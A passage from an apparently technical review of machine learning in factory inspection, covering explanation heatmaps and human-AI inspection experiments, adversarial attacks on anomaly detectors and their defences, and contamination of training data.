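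Comparing several explanation methods is a weaker test, because methods that agree can all miss what the network relied on. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, applied Grad-CAM and two other methods to the same network and eight chest X-rays. The Grad-CAM heatmaps had an average correlation of 0.92 with those of one method and 0.63 with those of the other. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, cite comparisons in which different methods gave strikingly different results for the same classifier.

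An explanation that is useless to an inspector can still help engineers find a flaw in a model, if it is faithful. Vieira and colleagues, for example, used the values inside their network as evidence that it was recognising individual bearings. Sometimes a plant can use a simpler model that needs no separate explanation method, such as a linear regression, where an engineer can read each sensor's contribution from its coefficient. On the simulated Tennessee Eastman faults, such regressions also beat the autoencoder.

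### Finding the altered sensor

Researchers need alarms with a known cause to test whether an explanation correctly identifies it. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used attacks that altered a sensor reading or the value of an actuator, such as a valve. The 156 alterations came from two water-system test sites in Singapore and the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

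The team trained three types of neural network (a convolutional network, a GRU and an LSTM) to predict the next set of values from the previous 50. A large average prediction error set off the alarm. The simplest explanation ranked the components by prediction error. Earlier research had suggested that this works well. In one study, the altered component was among the top few in eight of ten attacks.

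On the larger collection of attacks, the altered component ranked first in only 39% of detected cases with the convolutional network, 30% with the GRU and 24% with the LSTM. It ranked in the top ten in 66–72% of cases. This ranking is about as faithful as an explanation can be, since each component's error is one of the terms in the alarm score. But it often puts the wrong component first because the rest of the plant reacts to the false value. In one attack on a chemical sensor, the GRU raised the alarm more than 100 seconds after the attack began, when the reactions of other components had pushed the total error over the threshold.

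Fung and colleagues also tested SHAP and LEMNA, which fits a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input. The table shows the average position of the altered component in each ranking, as a percentage of the full list, so lower is better. The "ideal window" is a stretch of data that begins exactly when the attack does.

| Network | Errors, at detection | SHAP, at detection | LEMNA, at detection | Errors, ideal window | SHAP, ideal window | LEMNA, ideal window |
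|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 18.7% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 16.4% | 16.7% | 11.2% |
| GRU | 14.1% | 19.3% | 24.2% | 14.6% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| LSTM | 17.1% | 21.4% | 23.6% | 17.7% | 17.1% | 10.7% |

At the moment of detection, the plain ranking of errors beat both more elaborate methods. LEMNA was best with the ideal window, but choosing that window requires knowing when the attack began, which an operator doesn't. LEMNA could be more useful afterwards, when engineers can try different starting times on stored data. It did about as well on attacks the networks had missed.

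Results also depended on the type of component. With the convolutional network and the ideal window, LEMNA's average position was 8.5% for sensors and 3.4% for actuators with a continuous range, but 29.1% for actuators with fixed settings such as on and off. A weighted combination of three methods did better than any single method, especially 25 to 50 seconds after detection.

These results may not carry over to ordinary faults. In a deliberate attack, the method always has an altered component to find. When a tank leaks, every sensor may be working correctly, so even with a perfect ranking of sensors, the operator would still have to work out that there is a leak.

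### Circuit boards at Siemens

An explanation that is only partly right could still help a person decide. Senoner and colleagues tested this in June and July 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. They recruited everyone available on one shift, 56 people who knew the products and had quality control experience. The main analysis covered 48 of them, excluding six who did not finish in time and two who approved every board. Siemens supplied the photographs and some of the funding.

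Each worker judged the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 172 good and 28 defective, and together the workers made 9,600 assessments. The defects included missing, wrong and faulty components. Workers could see a reference photograph of a good board and had 35 minutes for the whole task, or about ten seconds per board.

All the workers also saw a quality score between 0 and 100 for each board. The instructions explained that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the algorithm could make mistakes, but not how often. Workers were randomly assigned to see either the score alone (22 workers) or the score with a heatmap of the suspected defects (26 workers).

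With a cutoff of 90, the algorithm alone made only five mistakes. It rejected three good boards and passed two defective ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards passed and the share of defective boards detected, so for the algorithm it is

½ × (169/172 + 26/28) = 95.6%

The table compares this with the workers' average results. The share of good boards passed follows from the other two figures.

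| | Algorithm alone | Workers with score only | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards detected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Good boards passed | 98.3% | 95.2% | 99.6% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points, with a standard error of 2.2. They did not slow the workers, who took about five seconds per board in both groups.

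Workers who saw only the score did worse than the algorithm alone. They overruled about 13 of its 195 correct verdicts, while workers with heatmaps overruled about three. On the five boards the algorithm got wrong, the heatmaps prevented only about half an error per worker. Roughly 95% of the reduction in errors therefore came from workers overruling fewer correct verdicts.

The heatmap group did slightly better than the algorithm because its workers rejected fewer good boards. On average, each worker rejected fewer than one good board, while the algorithm rejected three. Each missed about two defective boards, the same as the algorithm. Nineteen of the 26 workers had a higher balanced accuracy than the algorithm.

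Participants overruled wrong verdicts in 126 of 130 decisions with heatmaps and 95 of 110 without. These figures are uncertain because all the decisions concern the same five photographs, and other mistakes could have been much harder to spot.

The experiment also didn't involve a neural network. The algorithm used a standard structural similarity formula to compare each photograph with photographs of good boards, and the heatmap showed where they differed. The results therefore show how people use an anomaly map, which a network such as PatchCore can also produce. They are weaker evidence about Grad-CAM and similar methods, whose heatmaps can reflect what the model computed less accurately.

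Senoner and colleagues argue that, on the AI's side, the heatmap contains no more information than the score, since the predictions are the same. But it shows the worker where the suspected defect is. The team repeated the task online with people who did not know the product, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come just from knowing where to look.

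### Radiologists and a neural network

The same paper includes a similar experiment from 2024, in which 113 radiologists in the United States each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one lesion. All the radiologists saw a neural network's score, and 52 also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap.

Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with heatmaps and 79.1% without, compared with 82.2% for the network alone. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the group with heatmaps did better only because it raised fewer false alarms.

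Radiologists with heatmaps followed 82.1% of the network's correct verdicts, compared with 72.4% for those without. But they overruled 50.8% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 57.7%, which is the opposite of the Siemens result. The network made only five mistakes, so the seven-point difference on wrong verdicts could be due to the particular X-rays. Still, better overall accuracy does not prove that people have become better at catching the model's errors.

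Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier medical experiment in which explanations helped less, raising accuracy by only 1.5 points. They suggest that participants may have lost trust because some of them also saw a deliberately biased model.

### Chocolate bars and misplaced highlights

Müller and colleagues designed two experiments to separate the effects of right and wrong highlights. In each, 30 people from a university participant pool inspected photographs of a chocolate mould holding 81 bars. They first saw a verdict, "faulty" or "okay", and then had five seconds to find any fault and decide for themselves. In half of the AI-supported trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

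The AI was simulated, so the researchers could choose when it was wrong. In 70% of trials, both the verdict and any box were correct. The rest were split equally between missed faults, false alarms and misplaced boxes, in which the "faulty" verdict was correct but the box surrounded an intact bar. The first experiment used six kinds of fault. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind to see, and made the lighting uniform.

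The table shows how often people made the wrong final decision. For trials without boxes, the "misplaced highlight" row covers ordinary correct "faulty" verdicts, which serve as the comparison.

| Type of trial | Share of trials | Experiment 1, no box | Experiment 1, box | Experiment 2, no box | Experiment 2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault correctly detected | 46.7% | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
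| Misplaced highlight | 10% | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed fault | 10% | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Good mould correctly passed | 23.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| False alarm | 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the changes in the first two rows are statistically significant. Correct boxes prevented many errors. Although misplaced boxes caused many others, the boxes reduced the error rate over all trials from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. They also cut the average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds in the first experiment and from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds in the second.

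Eye tracking showed why misplaced boxes did harm. In the second experiment, people spent 1.6 seconds looking at the rest of the mould when a box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds in the matching trials without boxes. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of the trials with misplaced boxes, compared with 75% of those without boxes. Many seem to have checked the marked bar, seen that it was intact and concluded that the verdict was wrong, although it was correct in every trial with a misplaced box.

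People with box support made errors in about half of the trials with misplaced boxes and about half of those with missed faults. Misplaced boxes did harm because people lost the benefit of a correct verdict. Showing the verdict alone may therefore be more helpful when a model's verdicts are reliable but its highlights are not.

### When the two findings are compatible

In both the Siemens and chocolate studies, people made fewer errors overall when they could see where the supposed defect was, so the results do not contradict each other. The chocolate experiments also included many trials with misplaced highlights, which were analysed separately, whereas Senoner and colleagues split their results by whether the verdict was right.

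The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of its verdicts that are correct, Δ*f* the change in how often people follow a correct verdict, and Δ*r* the change in how often they overrule a wrong one, then

change in accuracy = *a* × Δ*f* + (1 − *a*) × Δ*r*

At Siemens, the network was right on 97.5% of boards (*a*). Accuracy rose by 5.1 points on those boards and by 10.5 points on the rest, so the overall gain was 0.975 × 5.1 + 0.025 × 10.5 = 5.2 points. For the radiologists, *a* was 90%. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 9.7 points when the network was right and lowered it by 6.9 points when it was wrong. Because the network was usually right, their accuracy still rose overall, by 0.9 × 9.7 − 0.1 × 6.9 = 8.0 points.

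This balance can be very different in a factory where inspectors recheck only the parts that the model rejects. In the earlier example of a line making 100,000 parts a day, only about 9% of rejected parts were defective, so *a* is 9% for the verdicts that the inspectors see. If heatmaps affected these inspectors as they affected the radiologists, accuracy would fall by 5.4 points. With the changes measured at Siemens, it would rise by about ten points. Neither experiment tested a mix in which most alarms were false, and people would probably behave differently in that case. A plant would have to measure the effect on its own rejects.

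A similar calculation applies to misplaced highlights. In the second chocolate experiment, a correct box on a correctly detected fault reduced the error rate by 30.8 points, while a misplaced one increased it by 24.8. Assuming again that people would not change their behaviour as the boxes got worse, boxes would have reduced errors on these moulds as long as fewer than about 55% of them were misplaced, and the actual share was about 18%.

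Highlights could also help inspectors deal with false rejects. When the simulated AI raised a false alarm in the second experiment, the box cut the average decision time from 4.1 to 3.1 seconds without a significant change in errors. At that rate, an inspector with a thousand false rejects a day would save about 17 minutes. However, the marked spot is easy to judge on chocolate moulds because any visible deviation counts as a fault. It may take more judgment on a part with harmless scratches and reflections.

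Differences between the participants and tasks may also have contributed. The Siemens workers averaged 13.8 years of experience, had a reference photograph and could spend about ten seconds per board. The chocolate inspectors were mostly young adults without such experience, and had at most five seconds. In both experiments, 14% of the circuit boards and two thirds of the moulds had defects, respectively. These rates are far higher than in most factories, so participants had more reason to keep looking for defects.

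### Trust as reliance that tracks accuracy

For a factory, a useful definition of trust is that people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong verdicts, and under-reliance means overruling correct ones. People often measure trust with a questionnaire instead, but a high rating could mean that users trust a bad model.

By this definition, more reliance is not always better. An inspector who follows every verdict makes the same mistakes as the model, and one who follows a random 80% of verdicts is no better at telling correct verdicts from wrong ones. A simple measure of this ability is the percentage of correct verdicts an inspector follows minus the percentage of wrong verdicts they follow. It is zero for both inspectors and 100 points for a perfect one.

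| | Follow correct verdicts | Follow wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% | 79.9 points |
| Siemens, with heatmap | 98.6% | 3.1% | 95.5 points |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% | 30.1 points |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 82.1% | 49.2% | 32.9 points |

With heatmaps, the Siemens workers were much better at following the network when it was right and rejecting its answer when it was wrong. The radiologists mainly followed the network more often, whether it was right or wrong, and the gap between how often they followed right and wrong answers hardly changed.

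When a highlight is misplaced, people can rely too much on the explanation and too little on the verdict at the same time, which complicates the usual distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance. In the chocolate experiments, a box in the wrong place led people to reject a correct verdict. Müller and colleagues found little sign that participants blindly obeyed the AI itself. Most still searched the rest of the mould, but for less time.

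The law requires human oversight for some AI systems. A person who can overrule a model adds protection only if they do so mostly when the model is wrong. The Siemens workers who saw only a score could overrule the algorithm, and their decisions were worse than the algorithm's.

### What operators want and whether they use it

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, only one of whom listed manufacturing as a field. Four had used anomaly detection based on machine learning. They complained of false alarms that led to "wild goose chases" and of alerts with too little context for them to trace the cause.

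Survey respondents rated imperfect lists of suspected components from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). A list of ten components scored 4.3 if it omitted the attacked component in 5% of attacks, 2.9 if it did so in 20%, and 1.6 if it did so in 40%. A list of all 34 components, which could never omit the attacked one, scored 2.4. No list scored above 2.1 at roughly the error rates the team measured for a plain ranking of prediction errors. Their combined method could reach about 3.1 with a list of 20 components. Two respondents said that operators and organisations would be unlikely to trust a model with high error rates.

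These are opinions about a hypothetical tool from seven people, too few to represent a profession. Subhash Lakshminarayana, an expert on industrial control systems at the University of Warwick, went further in Communications of the ACM, calling the lack of explanations a major barrier to using machine-learning anomaly detectors in real systems, but this is also one person's opinion. Something that hinders adoption also doesn't necessarily cause errors. The Siemens workers could do their job without heatmaps, but did it less well.

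*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) reviews research which found that people often lose trust in a machine after it makes errors, particularly if it acts on its own. If it only gives advice, trust can recover over time. People also tend to shift responsibility for decisions onto machines. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to show how these tendencies develop over months of using the same heatmaps.

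Fatigue is another reason for caution. In a European project that worked with photographs of Philips shavers and car air vents, Rožanec and colleagues report that people labelled images less accurately as time went on, and attribute this to tiredness. The Siemens workers inspected for at most 35 minutes, whereas a tired inspector near the end of a shift may be more inclined to check only the coloured spot.

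Rožanec and colleagues propose checking inspectors' attention by showing them artificial images with known answers. A plant could measure how much inspectors rely on the model in a similar way, by mixing parts known to be good or defective into the normal stream and recording whether inspectors follow the model's verdicts. The test would need enough cases where the model is wrong. At the Siemens algorithm's error rate of 2.5%, collecting 50 wrong verdicts would take about 2,000 parts, so saving past mistakes and showing them again would be quicker. The set should also include parts that the model correctly rejected but highlighted in the wrong place, since checking the verdicts alone would miss that problem.

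## Attacks on a model's inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A new lamp or an ageing sensor can also change a model's inputs by accident, but an attacker can choose the change that does the most harm. These attacks leave the model itself unchanged, whereas poisoning and backdoor attacks corrupt its training data.

### A worst case within a limit

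The attacker looks for the most damaging change within a fixed limit. In most image studies, the limit applies separately to each of the three colour values of a pixel. Cameras commonly store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to between 0 and 1. A limit of 2/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower each value by up to two steps on the original scale. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (Cao, Lin and Chen, 2024) uses this limit to keep the change imperceptible. Other studies allow eight steps, about 3% of the full range.

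Random noise can be as large as an adversarial perturbation, but it isn't chosen to change the model's score, so its effects on the score largely cancel out. Distribution shift can be much larger and tends to affect many parts in a similar way, whereas an adversarial example may work on only one photograph.

A model that withstands every change within a limit also withstands any noise within that limit, but it may still fail under a new lamp. A lamp that makes the picture 10% brighter raises a pixel value of 200 by 20, well outside a limit of eight.

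For a classifier *f* with loss function *L*, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value *i*

where *x* is the original photograph, *y* its correct label and ε the limit. An anomaly detector gives a score instead of a label, so the attacker raises the score of a good part to cause a false reject, or lowers the score of a defective part to cause an escape.

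### How gradient methods search for it

Attackers cannot try every combination of changes to a photograph, because even if each value could only go up or down by the full limit, a photograph with *n* values would have 2ⁿ altered versions. Attackers who know the model instead use the gradient of the loss with respect to each value.

The fast gradient sign method moves every value in the image once, by the full limit, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each step, it resets any value that has passed the limit to the limit, and recalculates the gradient, which changes as the image changes.

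Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst case. A model that resists one of these attacks may still fail against a better one, so its measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

### A worked example with 196,608 values

A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the size Cao and colleagues used, has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. Suppose a simple linear detector multiplies each value by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. Each value alone has almost no influence on the total.

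If the attacker changes every value by 2/255 and matches each change to the sign of its weight, all the effects add up:

196,608 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.54

If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel. The standard deviation of the total is

√196,608 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 0.0035

so the score typically moves by about 0.003. The attack is more than 400 times as effective as noise of the same size.

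Suppose the detector rejects parts with a score above 0, and a cracked part scores 1. Random noise leaves the score very close to 1, but the attack lowers it to −0.54, so the part passes. An engineer could test this detector with random noise for years without seeing it fail, so such tests are weak evidence that a detector can withstand an attack.

For small changes to the input, a neural network's gradients play much the same role as a linear model's weights, even though the network is not linear. The effect is large because an attacker can change so many values in a photograph at once.

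### Attacks on image inspection

Cao and colleagues attacked five anomaly detectors on MVTec AD. The detectors' average AUROCs fell from between 85% and 99% to between 0% and 2.3%. Three later studies found the same weakness in other detectors and proposed defences: *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025), *PatchGuard* (Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues, 2025) and *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025). Khan and Krawczyk's detector works like PatchCore but uses a more recent pretrained network and needs only a few good photographs per product (four in the version shown here).

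The table gives results for MVTec AD. All the attacks are versions of PGD, in which the attacker knows the model.

| Detector | Tested by | Limit per value | AUROC, unaltered images | AUROC, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| AdvRAD (defended) | Cao and colleagues | 2/255 | 93.9% | 81.1% |
| PatchCore | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 99.1% | 7.2% |
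| COBRA (defended) | Mirzaei and colleagues | 2/255 | 89.1% | 75.1% |
| PatchCore | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 99.1% | 3.9% |
| PatchGuard (defended) | Nafez and colleagues | 8/255 | 88.1% | 71.1% |
| Four-photograph detector | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 97.5% | 25.8% |
| Four-photograph detector (defended) | Khan and Krawczyk | 8/255 | 97.7% | 76.2% |

The undefended detectors did far worse than chance. The attacks reversed the order of the scores, so the detectors rated most defective parts as more normal than most good ones. Besides MVTec AD, Nafez and colleagues also attacked PatchCore on VisA, BTAD and the metal parts of MPDD, where its AUROC fell to between 1.7% and 6.8%.

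Khan and Krawczyk's attack on the four-photograph detector took 20 steps, compared with 1,000 in the two PatchCore tests. It also followed the gradient of a substitute network that imitates the detector's distances, because the nearest stored vector can switch from one step to the next and make the detector's own gradient unreliable. Because of these differences, the detector is not necessarily sturdier than PatchCore, even though it kept 25.8%.

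### AUROC under attack is not an escape rate

In these tests, the researchers tried to make the model reject good parts and pass defective ones at the same time. An attacker who only wants defective parts to pass has no reason to alter the inputs for good parts.

The detector in the earlier lamp example has a threshold of 16 and a standard deviation of 2. A hypothetical attack can move any of its scores by 6.

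| Attack | Average score, good / defective | AUROC | Escape rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 20 | 99.98% | 2.3% | 0.135% |
| On defective parts only | 10 / 14 | 92.1% | 84.1% | 0.135% |
| On both | 16 / 14 | 24.0% | 84.1% | 50% |

The escape rate is the same in both attacks, although the AUROC is 92.1% in one and 24.0% in the other. An AUROC near zero shows that an attacker can move the scores a long way, but it does not measure how many defects would escape.

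### How the defences work

The usual defence for a classifier is adversarial training, which applies attacks to the training examples and adjusts the model to classify the altered versions correctly. An anomaly detector trains only on good parts, so its training never includes a defective part altered to lower its score. Nafez and colleagues added adversarial training to PatchCore and five other detectors, and none exceeded 26.7% under attack on MVTec AD.

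PatchGuard and COBRA fill this gap with artificial defects. PatchGuard finds a region that is probably part of the object rather than the background, distorts a small rectangle there, and trains on both the good and the distorted image, with and without attacks. COBRA also distorts good photographs, but discards results that still look normal. When Mirzaei and colleagues ran COBRA without artificial defects, its AUROC under attack fell from 75.1% to 10.8%.

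The defences may be weaker against an attacker trying to hide a logical defect, such as a missing wire, because training on artificial anomalies worked badly for SimpleNet and GLASS on the Valeo component. None of the four studies used that component.

Cao and colleagues' detector, AdvRAD, adds noise to the photograph and then restores it with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. Because the model has learned only what good parts look like, it tends to remove both the attack and the defect. The score depends on the difference between the original and restored photographs, so a defective part still stands out.

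The team had first tried cleaning the photograph with a diffusion model and passing the result to CFA. This failed because the cleaning also removed defects. With light cleaning, the AUROC was 93.2% on unaltered images but 22.7% under attack. Heavier cleaning raised the AUROC under attack to 53.2%, about the level of guessing, but lowered it to 78.7% on unaltered images.

Khan and Krawczyk leave the pretrained network unchanged. Their program scores eight versions of each photograph, most shifted by a few pixels, and takes the median score at each position. Shifting the photograph can misalign the attack with the network's grid of patches. A small additional network moves the features back towards those of unattacked images. Under attack, this network alone gave a slightly higher AUROC than the full defence (78.4% compared with 76.2%), but adding the shifted versions made the heatmaps considerably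 more accurate.

### How far to trust the defended scores

A serious test of a defence must include an attacker who knows about it. When Khan and Krawczyk adapted their attack to the defence, the AUROC fell from 76.2% to 67.1% on MVTec AD. On MPDD it fell to 55.4%, little better than guessing. When Cao and colleagues made the attack allow for the random noise that the AdvRAD detector adds, the detector's score on VisA fell from 81.3% to 73.9%.

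On carpet, COBRA's AUROC was 60.7% without an attack and 84.9% with one. An attacker can always leave the photograph unchanged, so the worst-case AUROC can't be higher than the AUROC without an attack. Either the attack missed the most damaging changes or one of the figures is wrong. If carpet counted as 60.7% under attack, COBRA's average under attack would be at most 73.5%.

The averages also hide poor scores on some products. COBRA scored 99.5% under attack on grids but 36.4% on screws, and AdvRAD scored below 40% on cables and pills.

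### What the defences cost

PatchGuard's AUROC on unaltered MVTec AD images is 11 points lower than PatchCore's, and COBRA's is 10 points lower. Part of the gap comes from differences in design. To isolate the effect of adversarial training, Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without it, and its average AUROC on unaltered images from ten other datasets rose from 84.1% to 90.7%.

Both teams consider a slight loss of ordinary accuracy acceptable, but a loss of eleven points may not be slight in a factory. If the scores of good and defective parts were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 99.1% would correspond to a PG2 of about 90%, and one of 88.1% to about 35%. On a line that makes 99,900 good parts a day, the number going to manual inspection each day would rise from about 9,800 to 65,000, even if nobody ever attacked the plant.

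PatchGuard's 71.1% under attack would correspond to a PG2 of only about 10%, even if the plant could choose the best threshold for the attack. The defence weakens an attack but doesn't keep the inspection station useful during one.

Khan and Krawczyk's defence reduces accuracy less. The AUROC on unaltered images rose by 0.2 points on MVTec AD and fell by 1.7 on VisA and 2.4 on MPDD. The main drawback is computing time, because the network has to process eight versions of each photograph. PatchCore needed 0.17 seconds per image in its original tests, so at that speed eight versions would take 1.4 seconds one after another. A line that makes 100,000 parts in 24 hours allows 0.86 seconds per part, so it would need faster hardware or parallel processing.

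Diffusion models are similarly slow because they normally remove noise in many steps. Cao and colleagues considered this too slow for real-time detection, so they designed AdvRAD to restore the image in a single step.

### Vibration and condition monitoring

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021), Chen and Yan attacked six neural networks that diagnose bearing faults from the CWRU recordings. The networks had ten possible labels, one for healthy bearings and nine for combinations of fault location and pit size. All six were more than 99% accurate before the attacks. With any wrong label counted as a success, the PGD attack's average success rate ranged from 92% to nearly 100% across the networks.

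Forcing a particular label was much harder. Five of the six networks gave the label the attacker wanted in at most 31% of attempts, and the sixth did so in 96.5%. Chen and Yan note that the attacks easily made the networks mistake one fault for another but seldom made them label a faulty bearing healthy. A maintenance team would still replace a bearing whose fault was misidentified, but might leave a damaged one in the machine if the network labelled it healthy.

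The changes were also fairly large. By the study's measure, the added signal had roughly an eighth to a quarter of the energy of the original. An attacker may not need a smaller change, because people can't read much from a raw vibration signal.

The networks may also have been unusually easy to fool. Because each pit size had its own label, most of the test recordings must have come from bearings in the training set, as in the leaky tests described earlier. A model that generalises to new bearings might respond differently to an attack.

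*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) simulated an attacker who didn't know the victim's model but had similar training data and knew which 12 summary numbers the model received, such as the peak and the average strength of the vibration. The attacker used a substitute network, hoping that changes that fooled it would also fool other models.

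The largest changes lowered the F1 score of a random forest from 1 to 0.83 and of a small neural network from 1 to 0.95, while a nearest-neighbour method stayed at 0.99. With somewhat smaller changes, the random forest reported a fault in 498 of 658 healthy samples but missed only three of 3,693 faulty ones. The neural network raised no false alarms and missed four faulty samples.

The experiment altered the 12 numbers after the program had calculated them from the vibration. An attacker who could only shake the machine or tamper with a sensor might be unable to produce the same combination of numbers. Both studies are more than five years old, and newer public tests of attacks on vibration models are hard to find.

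Detectors that monitor process sensors are open to evasion too, and Khan and Krawczyk cite earlier work that demonstrated it on autoencoders.

### What an attacker would need

The image experiments assume an attacker who knows the model and can change every value of the photograph. *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks* (Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues, 2022) describes an inspection station at the Philips factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, that gives an idea of what gaining that access would require. A camera photographs the logo just printed on a product, inside a box that keeps the light constant. A network on an industrial server then determines whether the product continues or goes to waste. Staff train the network on a separate server and copy the finished model across by hand.

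The attacker needs a motive. A saboteur might want defective shavers to reach customers, and an extortionist might want to stop the line. A supplier whose parts must pass the customer's inspection has a financial motive to fool it. None of the studies described here measures how common such motives are.

The attacker also needs access to the image data or to the scene in front of the camera. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists these separately from access to the model or its training data, because an attacker may have one without the other. Anastasiou and colleagues warn that densely connected factory systems and the move to open networks give intruders more ways in.

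Two recent papers describe an attack that hides changes in the transparency layer that some image files have. In *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report that the attack substantially reduced the performance of several models while the visible picture stayed the same. In *An Integrated and Robust Vision System*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) say such attacks are easy to carry out because most industrial models accept images with this layer. But cameras don't normally record transparency, so the attacker would have to alter the file after it left the camera. A plant could block the attack by refusing any image with a transparency layer. Jiang and colleagues also present a detection method that separates altered from unaltered images with an AUROC of 99.8%.

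It is less clear how much the attacker must know about the model. Chen and Yan consider full access impractical in most situations. When Mirzaei and colleagues used an attack that relies only on the model's outputs, COBRA's AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 89.1% to 83.4%, compared with 75.1% under PGD. But COBRA is a defended detector, so an undefended one could lose much more. Attackers may also already have part of a detector like PatchCore, because its pretrained network is often public. An attacker who knew which network a plant used could photograph good parts and build an approximate copy of the memory bank.

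An attacker who can reach only the part itself needs a change that survives the camera's optics, sensor noise and image compression, according to *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (2026). Stickers on road signs have done this, fooling classifiers from different distances and angles. A factory camera photographs parts from a more constant position, which would make the attacker's task easier. But a sticker on a product is itself an anomaly, and the next worker on the line may see it. A change of two brightness steps, chosen separately for every pixel, would be very hard to reproduce on a metal surface. None of the four image studies included a physical attack, and Khan and Krawczyk leave it to future work.

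### Someone with access may have simpler means

An intruder who can alter images on the inspection server may also be able to alter the model's verdict. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) points out that ordinary attacks on hardware or software can change a model's input or output without any special technique. Adversarial training does not protect against an intruder who changes the verdict after the model produces it.

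An invisible change also has limited value to someone who wants a defective part to pass, because the change doesn't need to be invisible if nobody looks at the photograph, and an inspector who does look can still see the defect. An adversarial example makes most sense for an attacker who can influence the image but not the verdict, such as the supplier, but that attacker has to make a change that still works once the camera has captured it.

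For most plants, protecting the path from the camera to the reject mechanism, including the server and the model file, is more urgent than buying a detector that resists adversarial examples. Protecting this path also guards against simpler attacks and doesn't reduce the detector's accuracy. The case for a resistant detector is stronger where outsiders supply the images, for example when a supplier photographs its own parts and sends the files to the customer.

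None of the studies described here documents a real attack on a working factory's model. Their evidence comes from researchers' own experimental attacks, mostly on public datasets. Real attacks may have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to publicise them and a plant could easily mistake a sudden rise in false rejects for the effect of a new lamp.

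## Errors and sabotage in training data

Unlike an altered photograph, corrupted training data change the model itself, so it keeps making the same mistakes until somebody finds the cause. The corruption can be accidental, as when a tired inspector files a scratched part under "good". Deliberately corrupting the data to change what a model learns is called poisoning. In both cases, the training program treats the scratched part as an example of a normal one.

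### How one stored defect hides others

Suppose PatchCore's threshold is 16. A patch showing a burned solder joint is at a distance of 20 from the nearest good vector in the memory bank, so the system rejects the part. If the bank also contains a vector from a photograph of another burned joint, at a distance of 5 from the patch, the patch's score falls to 5 and the part passes. A crack at a distance of 20 from the nearest good vector and 19 from the stored burn scores 19, so the system still rejects that part. The detector misses defects that resemble the stored one but still catches most others.

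Thinning the memory bank makes this worse, because it is more likely to keep a patch showing a burn than any one of many similar patches of clean metal. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write in *SoftPatch+* that this selection method covers the training data well but is more sensitive to contamination.

Mislabelled parts can also distort the threshold. In the earlier lamp example, good parts scored 10 on average and defective ones 20, both with a standard deviation of 2. If 5% of the supposedly good parts used to set the threshold are defective, their scores average 10.5 with a standard deviation of 2.96. The three-standard-deviation rule then gives a threshold of 19.4 instead of 16, and the escape rate rises from 2.3% to about 38%, even if the memory bank is clean.

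### How many defects get in

Contamination depends on how many defective parts a line makes and how carefully people sort them. If 0.1% of parts are defective and inspectors miss a quarter of them, a set of 300 "good" photographs has a 7% chance of containing a defect. On a new line where 10% of parts are defective, the same inspectors would leave about eight defects in the set.

Wang and colleagues test contamination of up to 40%. They justify this with a figure of 38.5% for defective products in some applications, but they cite a general survey of learning from wrongly labelled data, which is weak evidence about factories. They have better evidence that smaller amounts occur, because they found many unlabelled defects, mostly small scratches, in the training images for one of BTAD's three products.

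### Small losses at Valeo and Intel

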